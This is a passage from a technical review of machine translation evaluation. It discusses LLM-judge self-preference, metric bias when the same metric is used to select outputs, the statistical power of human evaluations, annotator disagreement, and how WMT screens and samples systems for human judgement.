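| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.92 | 82.23 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads by 2 points when it is one of the judges and comes fourth when it isn't. This difference could reflect self-preference, but the two sets of judges also used different prompts, and no human scores show which ranking is right. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained little from judging itself, ranking fifth among the models without reasoning under its own panel and sixth under GPT-OSS. Qwen3.8-Max came fifth in both rankings, although a related model was on the panel.

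In the 2025 WMT data for English–Czech, people scored DeepSeek-V3 at 85.1 and GPT-4.1 at 80.8. As a judge, GPT-4.1 reversed that order and scored its own translations 2.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Command A, a judge from a different company, also put GPT-4.1 ahead, by 2.8 points, so the reversal doesn't look like self-preference. Both judges apparently overrated the same qualities in GPT-4.1's translations. A team therefore can't remove this kind of bias just by choosing a judge from another company.

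Like other metrics, LLM judges can give misleading scores when developers also use them to select outputs. When Pombal and colleagues used a small judge model, Prometheus 2, to choose among candidate Chinese–English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 fell by 0.8 points and chrF by 2.8.

Some of the newest translation systems work this way. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text eight times, revising the previous attempt each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares the candidates in pairs, in both orders, and the system outputs the overall winner.

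Wu and colleagues had good reason to use an LLM judge. They drew eight random translations of each source text in the 2025 WMT data and compared the metrics' rankings with the human one. The best trained metric had a Kendall's τ of 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian, close to chance, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.22 and 0.31. But selecting translations with an LLM judge moves the interference to evaluations that use the same judge or a similar one. According to *Hy-MT3*, the top-ranked official entry in the 2026 WMT metrics competition was Gemini 3.6 Flash, a close relative of the judge that selected UvA-MT's translations. An evaluator who ranks systems with the best available judge may be using the one that developers have already used to select their outputs.

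### Languages where metrics are untested

Large metric differences can also be misleading when nobody has tuned a system to the metric. Most learned metrics were trained on ratings in widely used languages, and many are built on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in 100 languages. In a language outside those 100, the metric's scores may not distinguish good translations from bad ones.

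In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested translation into Hausa, which has 58 million speakers and was included in XLM-RoBERTa's training, and Fongbe, which has 2.3 million speakers and was not. Four models translated 2,500 English sentences into each language, and three evaluators per language rated 50 sentences from each of the three best models.

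For Fongbe, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest COMET-22 score but was last by a wide margin on both BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts matching words). Its COMET-22 lead was 5.7 points, nearly four times the difference that corresponded to 95% agreement in Microsoft's data. Adjovi and colleagues considered the Qwen translations too poor to show to evaluators, so no human score confirms that they were the worst. Among the other three models, human evaluators ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, but it had the lowest COMET-22 score.

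This may be because of how the metric represents text internally. In a working model, embeddings of unrelated texts in one language typically have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. XLM-RoBERTa's average was above 0.99 for both Hausa and Fongbe, so the metrics built on it had almost no basis for distinguishing sentences. The reference translations were also poor. In a sample of 50 pairs, one "Fongbe" reference was in Chinese and another was a string of corrupted characters.

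For Hausa, all five metrics put Claude Sonnet 4 first, but people preferred GPT-4o Mini. This is weaker evidence because the metric differences were small and 50 sentences are too few to settle a close comparison. Adjovi and colleagues recommend chrF++ as the main metric for such languages and consider human evaluation mandatory for these two.

WMT's organisers made a similar choice in 2025. They used only chrF++ for English–Bhojpuri and English–Maasai because nobody had established that their usual metrics worked for these languages. The metrics agreed least with each other on Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi.

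For Bhojpuri, chrF++ correctly identified the three best systems but was unreliable further down the ranking. It gave IRB-MT 28.9 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 28.8, while human raters gave them 59.6 and 1.7. For Maasai, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters placed it well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human scores for Maasai are also doubtful, because even the human translation received only 9.6 out of 100, and different annotators' scores on the same items correlated at just 0.17. The organisers also found that many systems had written Swahili instead of Maasai. For some languages, a team may therefore have to find better annotators before it can use either stage of the rule.

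### Mixing metrics and switching metrics

A common remedy for metric bias is to average several metrics, so that a system can't score well by exploiting the flaws of just one. This works to the extent that the metrics' errors are independent. In the re-ranking example, the metric used to choose the outputs overrated the system by 6 points. Another metric with errors of similar size, correlated with the first metric's at 0.5, would overrate it by 3. Averaging the first metric with four metrics like this gives a score 3.6 points too high, which still ranks the system above its better rival. If the other four metrics had unrelated errors, the average would be only 1.2 points too high, and the ranking would be correct.

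WMT's 2025 mixture gave equal weight to five scores, three from metrics trained on similar human ratings and two from LLM judges. The organisers had warned that such trained metrics correlate strongly with each other, and that some participants had used GEMBA as a reward. In Egyptian Arabic, the three trained metrics outweighed the two judges.

The way researchers test metrics may add to this shared error. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), WMT's standard tests favor metrics that weight accuracy of meaning more heavily than fluency. Developers who use those tests to choose between designs will tend to produce metrics that share this bias.

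Another remedy is to score systems with a metric that their developers did not use. Pombal and colleagues tested both remedies on the 2024 WMT data, using every pair of systems that included Unbabel's MBR system. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over language pairs. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All opponents | Three strong opponents |
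|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (the interfering metric) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Mixture of the other metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Neither remedy did better than the interfering metric. The chrF result also shows that using a very different metric can make the evaluation worse. MBR decoding with a trained metric often picks wording further from the reference, which chrF penalises even when the translation is good. Yet across all systems in the 2026 WMT competition, *Hy-MT3* reports a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.890 for chrF, compared with 0.822 for XCOMET-XXL and 0.724 for CometKiwi. A metric's overall accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it scores systems tuned to a different metric.

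MintAdjust is Pombal and colleagues' own correction. It uses translations from systems not tuned to a metric to learn how COMET-22 scores normally relate to other metrics' scores. For the tuned system, it then replaces each COMET-22 score with one predicted from the other metrics' scores. The gain is tiny, and the last column is based on only about 32 comparisons, so MintAdjust does not yet justify skipping human evaluation.

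*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluated the results with five other metrics and had people rate the English–Japanese output. The human ratings are the stronger safeguard because one of the five metrics, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as CometKiwi.

### Sending comparisons to people because of how a system was built

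Since no combination of metrics reliably removes the bias, a small score gap shouldn't be a team's only reason to use human judges. Before looking at the scores, the team can ask how each system was built. If developers trained a system on one of the ranking metrics or a similar metric, or used one to select its outputs, people should check any comparison it wins, however large its lead. The same applies when an LLM judge ranks a related model first, or when nobody has tested the metric on the target language.

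Under this rule, human judges would have checked Shy-hunyuan-MT's 15 first places. The rule needn't apply when such a system loses a comparison. If the metric overrates a system and still scores it well below a competitor, the system is probably worse, and the team can drop it without human evaluation. This holds only for metrics of the kind used to build the system, because others, such as chrF, may underrate it.

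It is hard to find out how a system was built. WMT required every participant in 2026 to complete a model card, and a company choosing a supplier could ask similar questions. But developers of commercial models seldom disclose their reward signals, and may not know whether a metric was used to filter some of their training data. For these systems, a team can look for disagreement between kinds of metric, which an average hides. In the 2025 English–Czech results, the system Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score, but GPT-4.1 and Command A, used as judges, both scored it far below the leaders. Human evaluators also rated it much lower, at 66.1 compared with 88.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

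Agreement between metrics is less informative because the metrics may share the same error. When a team uses human judges to check its threshold, it should therefore send them some pairs that include systems whose developers disclose little.

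## What human evaluation costs and how well it separates close systems

Under the two-stage rule, people judge the close pairs and any comparison in which the metric may favour one system. Close pairs are expensive to settle because detecting a small gap takes many judgements. If the judges share a bias, extra judgements stop helping, and another group of judges may rank the same systems differently.

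### Statistical power and sample size

Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation will show a statistically significant difference when there is a true gap of a given size. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum.

In a paired comparison, people score both systems' outputs for each input, and the evaluator tests the average difference. If g is the true gap and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single inputs, the number of inputs needed is

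n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / g)²

z₁ is the number of standard errors by which the observed difference must exceed zero, which is 1.96 for a 5% significance level. z₂ allows for chance sometimes making the observed difference smaller than the true gap. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

Scoring both systems on the same inputs reduces s, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the two systems' scores on the same input correlate at r, then s is 25 × √(2 × (1 − r)). It falls from 35.4 with no correlation to 25 with a correlation of 0.5, which halves the number of inputs needed. *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization* (Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues, 2012) recommends paired tests for this reason.

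The table gives rounded figures for s = 25 on a 0–100 scale.

| True gap | Inputs for 80% power | Inputs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | 70 |
| 5 points | 200 | 260 |
| 3 points | 550 | 730 |
| 2 points | 1,230 | 1,640 |
| 1 point | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 0.5 points | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many inputs, and each input needs two judgements, one per system. With 600 judgements for each of the five finalists in the earlier example, all on the same inputs, the team has 80% power to detect a gap of 2.9 points between two of them. With 150 judgements per system, the gap would have to be 5.7 points for the same power.

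For preference tests, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar formula. Detecting a preference with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the preferred system's share of votes minus one half. That is about 117 votes for a 65% win rate, 731 for 56%, and 26,300 for 51%. These figures exclude ties, so the number of comparisons needed is higher. Researchers use similar figures in practice. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, put the requirement for a 65% win rate at about 114 observations.

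Nobody knows the true gap in advance, so Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 votes. But the 95% margin of error on 50 votes is about 14 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 53%, and detecting a gap that small would take about 2,900 votes instead of the 731 needed at 56%. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would change the team's decision.

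The formula also assumes that judgements vary independently, which they don't when a few people each judge many items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes how to estimate power by simulation instead. The evaluator assumes a true gap and realistic variation between items and between raters, generates thousands of artificial evaluations, and runs the planned test on each. The estimated power is the share of tests that find a significant difference in the right direction.

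### How many judgements researchers collect

Card and colleagues used such simulations to assess human evaluations published at EMNLP 2019, a language processing conference. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers, and in 69% of the comparisons people had rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three workers and 100 items, had adequate power only for gaps of about 20 points or more on a 0–100 scale, given the variation typical of most of their datasets. The formula above gives a limit of about 7 points. The simulations gave a higher limit partly because they allowed workers to favour different systems, and three workers are too few to average out those differences.

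Small evaluations also exaggerate the gaps they find. Suppose two systems are 2 points apart and people judge both on 150 inputs. With s at 25, the measured difference must reach 4 points to be significant, which happens about one time in six. Any significant result in favour of the better system therefore shows at least twice its true lead.

Practice has changed little since. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. None used a power calculation to choose the sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance. The median was 170 samples and three annotators among papers that reported these numbers. If s is 25, 170 inputs would give 80% power to detect a gap of 5.4 points. The survey excluded translation, where evaluations tend to be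 larger.

Even large human evaluations of translation are often too small to separate close systems reliably. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons at Microsoft, with about 600 judgements per system. For each language pair, they found the threshold above which at least 95% of differences were significant. For English–French, the threshold was 3.8 points, but the median difference between the systems compared was 1.2. The median was below the threshold in nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons. They estimate that Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many judgements to detect half of the differences reliably.

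### Time and agreement in WMT's 2025 evaluation

Annotators in the 2025 WMT competition used the ESA protocol for 14 language pairs, judging items that were usually passages of about 100 words or more. Kocmi and colleagues report the average time these careful judgements took per item, from which the total hours can be calculated. Agreement is the average correlation between annotators on a control task they all completed.

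| Language pair | Annotations | Seconds per item | Total hours | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 7,562 | 23 | 48 | 2 | 0.64 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 7,562 | 40 | 85 | 3 | 0.96 |
| English–Maasai | 7,030 | 57 | 111 | 4 | 0.17 |
| English–Russian | 7,600 | 68 | 144 | 6 | 0.36 |
| English–Japanese | 7,182 | 89 | 178 | 40 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 7,524 | 96 | 201 | 39 | 0.23 |
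| English–Bhojpuri | 7,182 | 97 | 193 | 4 | 0.85 |
| English–Italian | 7,740 | 101 | 217 | 7 | 0.51 |

All 14 language pairs took about 2,100 hours. The 178 hours for English–Japanese covered 19 translations of each text, 18 by machines and one by people, with two annotations of every item. Detecting a 1-point gap between two systems would take about 9,800 judgements by the formula above. At 89 seconds each, that is 243 hours, more than WMT spent on all 19 translations.

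Published costs for human evaluation are rare. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) reports paying crowd workers the equivalent of $15 an hour to rate groups of related words. At that rate, the English–Japanese evaluation would have cost about $2,700 in wages. WMT's annotators for this language pair were professional translators or linguists, whose rates are probably higher.

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither annotation speed nor the number of errors marked predicted how well annotators agreed. The agreement figures are hard to compare between languages because the range of translation quality differs. Average scores ran from 0.9 to 78.5 for Egyptian Arabic, where annotators could easily agree that some translations were nearly worthless, but only from 67.8 to 89.2 for Japanese. As with metrics, a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation even if the annotators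 are just as careful. Still, a correlation of 0.28 means that single scores are noisy, so a team needs many of them to separate two systems.

### Why more judgements may not settle a close pair

Some annotators are consistently harsher than others, so collecting more judgements may not settle a comparison, as it would if annotators disagreed only at random. Freitag and colleagues gave six trained professionals similar amounts of Chinese–English work, with the same number of items from each system. The most lenient deducted an average of 3.5 points per item and the harshest 6.3. The averages for the eight machine systems differed by much less, from 5.0 to 5.9. If each system had gone to a different annotator, the ranking would have depended mainly on who judged which system.

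Raters' expertise matters too. Besides collecting the professionals' MQM scores, Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals and a group of crowd workers rate the same translations from 0 to 6. The table compares the resulting ranks with WMT's original ranking, which omits one human translation.

| Chinese–English translation | Professionals, MQM | Professionals, 0–6 | Crowd, 0–6 | WMT crowd, 0–100 |
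|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Human B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| VolcTrans | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| WeChat AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Tencent | 5 | 5= | 6 | 4 |
| OPPO | 6 | 5= | 4 | 7 |
| THUNLP | 7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepMind | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| DiDi NLP | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Online-B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The two groups of professionals reversed no pairs, although they were different people using different protocols. The crowd workers reversed 18 of the 45 pairs despite using the same scale as one of the professional groups. WMT's crowd ranking reversed 18 of 36, no better than chance. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the crowd's averages for several systems differed by only a few hundredths of a point. But the professionals rated both human translations well above every machine system, and the crowd missed this difference.

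One likely reason is that non-experts prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. WMT's English–German judges, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked a deliberately free human translation last of ten, while both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine system. More ratings from people with this preference would only make the wrong order look more certain.

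Unclear instructions can have the same effect. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and WMT's 2025 task asked for Cyrillic. A researcher who checked the annotations found that some annotators had marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error but given overall scores anywhere from 10 to 90. In the official results, Claude 4 and the commercial service ONLINE-B scored about 14 points higher than UvA-MT, which had written almost entirely in Latin script. When the researcher re-annotated 40 documents, the three systems scored about the same. This is one person's assessment, but it shows that even a large gap in human scores can depend on how annotators treat a single kind of error.

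### Which study designs give repeatable rankings

A team cannot remove every bias, but it can stop differences between annotators from favouring particular systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of doing this. They had professionals annotate translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three annotators for each document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings.

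Stable ranking probability is the chance that a repeated study will keep the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. Because a single reversal among those pairs counts as a failure, the measure is sensitive to close pairs, whereas average correlations mostly reflect pairs that are easy to separate.

Having the same person rate every system's translation of a given document helped most. For English–German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations at random. When one person rates all the systems, a harsh annotator lowers all their scores on that document, and the differences between systems stay about the same. Giving each annotator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. It evens out general harshness but not, for example, an annotator's dislike of a certain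 style in news articles.

Riley and colleagues also found that a fixed budget is better spent on one rating per item than on two ratings each for half as many items. A second rating of the same item reduces only annotator noise, while rating a new item also reduces the effect of chance variation between items. With the crowd-rating figures from Wei and Jia's study (21.4 points of annotator noise and 19.3 of variation in quality), rating 600 items once each gives a system's average a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for rating 200 items three times each. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) advises evaluators to count distinct translations as the sample size, not repeated ratings of the same ones.

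Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item, which seems to contradict this, but the two recommendations suit different situations. Extra ratings are the only way to gain precision when a team is limited to 100 inputs. A team that can add inputs should do that first and spread the work over enough annotators that no single person's preferences decide the result.

Evidence is mixed on whether to divide the work equally among annotators. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal shares did for English–Chinese. Pairs of English–Chinese annotators agreed less than English–German pairs on single documents (an average Kendall's τ of 0.29 compared with 0.40) but more on the overall ranking (0.85 compared with 0.69). The English–Chinese ranking was therefore much the same whichever annotator judged most of a set. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal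 shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on single documents.

A team can also standardise scores after the evaluation by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation. This helped most when the study had not followed the other recommendations. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proposes a more elaborate correction that estimates how reliable each annotator is and carries that uncertainty into the ranking. None of these methods guarantees a correct ranking, because a study in which all the annotators prefer literal translations can give the same wrong order every time.

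### Reporting systems that remain tied

Many close pairs stay unresolved, so ranking the systems in a single order would overstate the evidence. WMT instead reports a range of possible ranks for each system. Its organisers compare every pair with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired score differences by size. Suppose that A's score minus B's on five inputs is 12, 5, −3, 8 and −1. Ignoring the signs, the differences are ranked from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. Those in A's favour (12, 5 and 8) have ranks 5, 3 and 4, which add up to 12. Those in B's favour (−3 and −1) have ranks 2 and 1, which add up to 3. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time, so the difference is not significant.

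The organisers then sort the systems by average score. They extend each system's range up and down from its position until they reach a system that differs significantly from it. Finally, they draw a line between groups wherever no ranges overlap. These are the first five places for Czech–Ukrainian in 2025.

| System | Human score | Rank range | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 1–2 | 1 |
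| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 1–3 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.8 | 2–3 | 1 |
| GemTrans | 90.2 | 4–8 | 2 |
| Human translation | 90.1 | 4–6 | 2 |

The test found no significant difference between Gemini and GPT-4.1, or between GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it did find one between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT. All three share the winning group because their ranges overlap. A member of the winning group may still be significantly worse than the leader, so a team choosing a system should look at the ranges.

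Rank ranges do not show the size of a gap. In English–Chinese, the test separated Algharb (88.4) from Shy-hunyuan-MT (88.2), but not Shy-hunyuan-MT from Claude 4 (86.9). This can happen because the test depends mostly on how consistently one system wins, while a few very bad translations can lower a system's average. Chance may also play a part, because 19 systems form 171 pairs, and about nine of those would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the systems were equally good.

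The test also treats items as independent, although the English literary texts came from two chapters of one story. A system that gets a character wrong may repeat the mistake throughout, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of items. In their own significance tests, Riley and colleagues kept all the items from a document together to account for this.

### Showing that a gap is too small to matter

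Two systems in the same group may still differ in quality. One team overlooked this in 2018 when it claimed that its Chinese–English system had matched human translators. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), the team based its claim on finding no significant difference between ratings of the system's output and ratings of a professional translation. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann point out that a later evaluation with different methods found significant differences.

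To show that two systems are practically equal, a team needs an equivalence test. Before seeing any scores, the team sets a margin, the largest gap it would ignore. It then tests two claims, that A is better than B by at least the margin and that B is better than A by at least the margin. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it concludes that the true gap is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

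The examples below use a margin of 2 points and s = 25.

| Inputs | Observed lead of A | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.2 | −3.2 to 3.6 | unresolved |
| 600 | 0.2 | −1.5 to 1.9 | any gap is under 2 points |
| 600 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 | A is better, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | A is better, but by less than 2 points |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either of the first two rows, but only the second row gives a reason to stop paying for judgements. In the last row, the difference is significant but too small to affect the choice, so the team can pick the cheaper or faster system.

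Even if two systems are exactly equal, a team needs about 1,340 inputs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 2 points, slightly more than it would need to detect a 2-point gap. With the 600 inputs in the earlier example, the chance is about 25%, but it rises to 80% if the team widens the margin to 3 points. The team should set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much a gap would affect its users, because a margin chosen afterward can make almost any pair look equivalent.

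A team may also stop an evaluation that is unlikely to reach an answer. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann simulated evaluations with three planned checks. They stopped early if the p-value was above 0.5 or below about 0.022, a stricter threshold that compensates for testing more than once. This procedure used 990 judgements to match the average power of a fixed evaluation of 1,200. It saves money on pairs with very large or very small differences, but a high p-value at an early check does not show that two systems are equivalent. If the confidence interval still extends beyond the margin when the team stops, the team should report the pair as unresolved and publish the interval.

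## Choosing which systems and items people judge

Human judgements are partly wasted on systems that nobody would choose and on inputs that every system translates equally well. An evaluator can drop the weak systems, judge them less often, or pick inputs on which the systems are likely to differ. WMT used automatic scores to drop systems in 2025 but stopped doing so in 2026.

### How WMT screened systems in 2025

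A record 36 teams entered WMT's 2025 competition, and the organisers could not afford to have people judge every system. They used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* describes how AutoRank is calculated.

For most language pairs, its five metrics came from three families: LLM judges that don't use a reference translation (GPT-4.1 and Command A), trained metrics that use one (MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL), and a trained metric that doesn't (CometKiwi-XL). The organisers mixed the families because metrics that use a reference tend to be more accurate when it is good, but a poor reference doesn't affect the others.

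The metrics have different scales, so the organisers rescaled each one before averaging. If x is a system's average score on a metric, its scaled score is

z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

where the median, highest score and percentile are taken over all systems in that language pair. They then averaged the scaled scores with equal weights and converted the result to a scale from 1 (best) to N (worst), where N is the number of systems:

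AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (z_best − z) / (z_best − z_worst)

AutoRank is therefore not a simple ranking. If the leader is far ahead, the next system may score 3.4 instead of 2.

Dividing by the distance from the top score to the 25th percentile, rather than to the lowest score, keeps a few very low scores from shrinking the differences among the other systems. In English–Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1's scores ran from 23.2 to 84.5, but the 25th percentile was 56.1, so the divisor was 28.4 instead of 61.3. The formula has no such safeguard at the top, so one inflated high score increases the divisor and makes the differences among all other systems look smaller.

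The organisers first selected the eight best "constrained" systems, which had to be open, have at most 20 billion parameters and use only public data and models. They then added the best of the remaining systems until they had 18, or a few more for some language pairs. AutoRank became the official result for every system left out.

For Egyptian Arabic, human evaluation covered 18 of the 37 systems. These were the 15 with the best AutoRank and three small systems that ranked 18th, 22nd and 25th. Command A was the lowest-ranked large model included, and AyaExpanse-32B was the highest-ranked one left out. The table shows their scaled scores, calculated from the published averages.

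| Metric | Median | Divisor | Command A | AyaExpanse-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 64.1 | 28.4 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Command A as judge | 67.7 | 21.3 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| MetricX-24 | −8.5 | 4.2 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.247 | 0.168 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.552 | 0.132 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AutoRank | | | 8.3 | 8.4 |

All three trained metrics favoured AyaExpanse-32B, while both LLM judges favoured Command A, which was one of the judges. Without its own scores, Command A's average would have fallen to 0.09 and AyaExpanse-32B would have taken its place in the human evaluation. Under the two-stage rule, people should have compared two systems this close. But when the number of places is fixed, the cut-off will often separate a close pair, so people judge only one of them.

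### Why nobody recovers a wrongly dropped system

Human judges corrected the metrics' overrating of Shy-hunyuan-MT, but they cannot correct the ranking of a good system that was excluded from human evaluation because of low metric scores. That system keeps its low automatic rank, and the organisers cannot count such errors because the excluded systems have no human scores.

There is some evidence that AutoRank's metrics were too weak to choose which systems people should judge. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the five metrics with the 2025 human scores on seven language pairs. System-level Kendall's τ averaged 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi-XL and 0.12 for XCOMET-XL, so even the best metric ordered only about 64% of system pairs correctly. A weighted combination of the three reached 0.26. These figures probably understate how well the metrics ranked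 the full field, since most of the weakest systems had already been removed. They also exclude the LLM judges.

The risk was greater in English–Bhojpuri, where the organisers screened with chrF++ alone. They selected both IRB-MT and Shy-hunyuan-MT as small systems, and people rated the two far apart despite their similar chrF++ scores. Two larger systems, CommandA-WMT and Mistral-Medium, were excluded despite higher chrF++ scores of 31.8 and 31.6, which don't show whether they were good or nearly useless.

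A team that screens its own systems should therefore set a lenient cut-off. In the earlier example of twenty equally good systems, dropping every system more than 2.6 points behind the top scorer would remove about half of them.

### What WMT did in 2026

For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to replace this screening with dynamic sampling, a form of adaptive sampling in which the results so far determine which system people judge next.

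*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, by Zouhar and colleagues, reports that the 2026 competition used dynamic sampling live, as the organisers had planned. The conference programme on Machine Translate lists the findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

Kanojia and colleagues' competition entry used seven models to translate each document under several prompts, producing up to 26 versions, and automatic metrics helped to choose one. In an early version that combined MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations appeared to be in the wrong language, although nine of these were false alarms. Most of the errors were in Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, which were new to the competition that year. The metrics had scored fluent Russian or Ukrainian above correct translations. Choosing systems for human evaluation with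 the same metrics could therefore have dropped a system that wrote correct Kazakh and kept one that wrote Russian. AutoRank's LLM judges might have prevented this, since their prompt named the target language.

The final version penalised translations in the wrong language and selected mainly by MetricX-24 score. When it kept a translation from a frontier model, human scores were within two points of those for the strongest competing systems. When it kept one from an open model specialised in translation, they were 14 to 17 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was almost the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5), so the groups were about equally hard. Selecting by MetricX-24 had therefore often produced a much worse translation than the best one available.

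The new procedure also makes the results harder to use. Kanojia and colleagues note that annotators judged different systems on different subsets of the test set, so one system's average may come from harder documents than another's. To compare chrF with the human ranking, they scored each system only on the documents that people had judged for it. Kendall's τ was 0.63 across 38 systems, so about one pair of systems in five was in the opposite order in the two rankings. GPT-5.5 came first on chrF but eighth in the human ranking. The chrF scores used machine-made references, 23% of which came from GPT-5.5.

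### How adaptive sampling works

Zouhar and colleagues propose a method in which people first judge five items from every system. The evaluator ranks the systems by their average scores and picks the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With four systems, the leader has a 48% chance of being picked and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. People judge the chosen system on the next item in a fixed list, the evaluator updates the ranking, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

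People judge every system on the same list of items, in the same order, so any two systems share all the items judged for the one that has had fewer judged so far. The evaluator can run paired tests on these shared items.

In the earlier example of a team with twenty systems and 3,000 judgements, the first round uses 100 judgements. If the ranking then stays the same, the system in first place receives about 806 of the remaining 2,900, the one in second place 403, and the one in last place 40. The table compares the standard error of the difference between two systems under three plans, assuming that single scores have a standard deviation of 25. The two-stage plan gives 600 judgements to each of five finalists.

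| Systems compared | Equal shares | Two-stage rule | 1/rank sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4th and 5th | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 19th and 20th | 2.9 | not judged | 5.2 |

Adaptive sampling is almost as precise as the two-stage rule for the top two systems, and it does not need a metric to find the finalists. It is much less precise than the two-stage rule for fourth and fifth place, and less precise than equal shares near the bottom. It also needs a long test set, since the leading system alone would need 811 different items.

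The first round is far too small to rank the systems reliably. After five judgements per system, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of 15.8 points, so a system that is 5 points better than another has a 38% chance of appearing worse. Unlike a metric screen, adaptive sampling lets a system recover from a poor start. Even the system in last place receives about 14 of every 1,000 further judgements, and its share grows as it rises in the ranking. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the ranking eventually becomes correct if every system always keeps some minimum chance of being picked.

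A system with lucky early scores soon gets more judgements, which correct its average, but a good system with unlucky early scores gets few. Its average therefore stays too low for longer, and a limited budget may run out before it recovers. A longer first round could reduce this problem. With 30 judgements per system instead of five, the chance of misordering the 5-point pair falls from 38% to 22%, but the first round then uses 600 of the 3,000 judgements.

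### Why the probabilities follow 1/rank

The choice of 1/rank depends on how much the evaluator cares about each place in the ranking. Zouhar and colleagues measure success with a weighted version of Kendall's τ:

τ_ω = Σ ω_i ω_j s_ij / Σ ω_i ω_j

The sums run over all pairs of systems. The term s_ij is 1 if the sample orders systems i and j correctly and −1 if it reverses them. A system's weight, ω, is 1/rank² in the main experiments, so the first four systems have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

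This measure depends heavily on the top of the ranking. With 15 systems, swapping the top two lowers τ_ω from 1 to 0.29, while swapping the bottom two has almost no effect. Ordinary Kendall's τ would fall to 0.98 in both cases.

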